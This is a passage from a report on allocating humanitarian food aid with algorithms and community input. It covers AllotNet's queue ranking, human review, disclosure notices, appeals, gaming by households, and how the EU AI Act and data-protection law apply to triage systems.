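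AllotNet's software may queue people but never reject them. This rule protects people from a refusal that nobody has reviewed, but waiting is little better than refusal for those too far down the queue for the budget to reach. In a demonstration with $12 million and 272,508 simulated households in need, the planner chose plans for 109,650. The other 162,858 got nothing, though none were rejected.

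The reviewer also needs to know how the queue is ranked. AllotNet's planner searches for the plans that close the most need per dollar, rather than for the hungriest households. Closing a given gap counts the same for a family of eight as for a family of two but costs more, so the planner tends to favour small families. Nowak also ran it on household surveys from several countries. In Kismayo, Somalia, it missed 23% of the households in the more food-insecure phases, compared with 43% for a simple rule that gave cash first to households with the worst food scores. Among refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, it missed 64%, compared with 38% for the simple rule. Nowak suggests using the model's need score to decide who is eligible and the planner only to choose each household's package.

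Nowak cites research finding that human oversight policies often fail in practice. A reviewer with hundreds of cases and no extra information will probably approve most of them. Agencies could make reviews more useful by asking for a written reason whenever a reviewer changes a household's priority, and by checking whether those changes favour one lineage.

### What to tell the people on and off the list

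An agency that can't settle the conflict to everyone's satisfaction can at least disclose how it chose. Under the kin-aware list, A1's household could receive this notice, in its own language and read aloud to anyone who wants that:

> We give food first to households that have too little and no relatives nearby who can feed them. The agency chose this rule on 3 March, after meeting the elders and, separately, the displaced families. You are not on this month's list because your relatives have enough food for you. We also considered a draw among the four poorest households, which would have given you a three in four chance of getting 50 units. If your relatives do not share, you have until Friday to tell the registrar or the nurse. We have kept some food for households whose relatives do not share.

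The agency has to run both rules on the same data to show what a rival rule would have done. If the lists are identical, nobody needs to settle that month which rule is right. But the kin-aware list and the elders' split have only B1 in common. Switching from the first to the second would add A1 to A6 and B2, and remove D1 and D2. People arguing over whether to respect local culture can then discuss which of these nine households should be on the list.

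The 412 Food Rescue system already does something similar for its staff by showing them how each group of participants ranked each suggested recipient. Lee and colleagues found that people liked this, and all said that taking part had improved their trust. But one volunteer learned from the comparison that staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which she cared about most. She trusted the charity less afterwards, though she still thought the algorithm was fair. Agencies should expect some disclosures to reduce people's trust in them, sometimes with good reason.

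An agency that allows appeals should hold some places back for the households that win them. In Lebanon, families could not appeal because the agencies had already committed the whole budget. Suppose an agency has 1,000 places and turns down 3,000 households, a tenth of them appeal, and a fifth of those appeals succeed. It then needs 3,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 60 places in reserve to correct its errors without taking aid from other families. Someone who did not draw up the list should hear the appeals. People also need more than one way to appeal, since a Gabooye family in Somaliland may not want to complain through the elder who left them out.

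Two checks after the distribution would tell the agency whether its rule worked:

- **Outsiders.** Compare the share of households without local relatives that fall short with the share of other households that do. After the elders' split and pooling, the figures are 100% and 25%. The agency has to sample from everyone living in the area, because a sample of recipients leaves out the very people it is looking for.
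- **Redistribution.** Visit some households a week or two later and ask what they gave, what they received and whether anyone told them to share. If a lineage pools everything, the agency can stop ranking its members. If A1's relatives have kept their food, it should release the reserve.

The agency should announce in advance what result would make it change the rule. Otherwise it can explain away any result it doesn't like.

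### Gaming, exposure and delay

Every design gives somebody a reason to misreport. Under group division, A2 to A6 could each hide 20 units. Lineage A would then appear to be 50 units short, and the groups' claims would total 190, so the agency would have to scale them all down. D1 and D2 would get about 49.5 units each instead of 60. If the minimum is set per household, a family can gain by registering as two households. Setting it per person largely prevents this.

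People can also exaggerate when they set weights. Suppose five residents want lineage membership to count for 0, 0, 5, 5 and 10 points. If the last resident says 100 instead of 10, the average rises from 4 to 22, but the median, or middle answer, stays at 5. Using the median removes most of the reward for exaggerating, but it doesn't protect a minority, whose answers rarely fall in the middle.

Some agencies keep their formulas secret to prevent gaming. The kidney simulations suggest that keeping only part of a formula secret may not help much, because changing the sizes of the scores made little difference as long as their order stayed the same. Publishing only the order of priorities may therefore reveal most of what people want to know, including most of what cheats need. Checking a random sample of claims seems better than secrecy, because honest families also need to know why the agency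 refused them.

Disclosure can endanger the people it should help. A camp owner could use a public list of households with no local kin to find out who has no protector. Publishing totals instead of names protects identities in a large camp, but not among ten households, where everyone knows the two displaced families, D1 and D2. The agency can give each household its own reasons in private, let an outside reviewer see the full comparison, and ask D1 and D2 what it may say about them in public. It should collect lineage data only if it will use them to check for exclusion, and should store them separately from the aid list.

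The usual objection to these methods is that an emergency leaves no time to consult a community. If 60 units last a household a month, D1's 10 units last five days, while the work with 412 Food Rescue took a year. In a sudden crisis, the agency should distribute a minimum immediately by its own rule, then consult people about later rounds while that food lasts. The provisional rule needs an end date because it will otherwise become permanent.

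The objection is weaker in a crisis that lasts for years, as in Kakuma, or returns every hungry season. People can also organise faster than the objection implies. The displaced villagers at Jebel Kujur agreed on a list by the next day, though they might have needed much longer to agree on how much kinship should count.

Consultation can also waste people's time. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of participation fatigue when people give their views repeatedly and nothing changes. If a village can decide how to share only 30 of the 150 units, the agency should say so at the start and not invite debate about all of them.

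An agency that spends money on meetings has less to spend on food. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues offer a test for such trade-offs and apply it to cash transfers in Ethiopia and employment services in Germany. Under their test, a design is optimal only when moving a dollar from one use to another would do no more good. They find that the best use of money depends on where a programme starts, so an agency with a badly biased list might gain more from a week of meetings than from a few extra rations, while one with a good list might not.

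### Legal limits

The European Union's AI Act lists two relevant uses as high-risk in point 5 of its Annex III. Entry 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to judge who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. Entry 5(d) covers AI for emergency calls and dispatch, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Entry 5(d) isn't restricted to public authorities, so it can apply to a private hospital.

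The duties for these systems include human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effects on people's rights. They do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems listed in Annex III as 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records a postponement from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

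The Act mainly binds companies that supply AI systems in the EU and organisations that use them there or are based there. It also reaches foreign organisations if people in the EU use the system's output. Much humanitarian triage falls outside it:

- A charity ranking its own caseload comes under entry 5(a) only if it acts for a public authority. Whether a government grant is enough to make it do so is less clear.
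- Purely military systems are exempt, which would cover a battlefield tool like those in DARPA's In the Moment programme.
- So are systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.
- A rule that people wrote entirely by hand, such as the START checks for sorting casualties, probably doesn't count as AI under the Act, even if a computer applies it. A proxy means test is a harder case, because its weights come from data.

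Nowak recommends meeting the high-risk requirements anyway, since a tool that ranks households can do the same harm whoever runs it. The requirements would improve record-keeping and review, but they don't cover whether kinship may count in the ranking.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect a person, and it allows organisations to process data on ethnic origin only on limited grounds. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 also restricts fully automated decisions. But UN agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a refugee in Kakuma whom WFP leaves off its aid list will usually have to rely on the agency's own appeal process.
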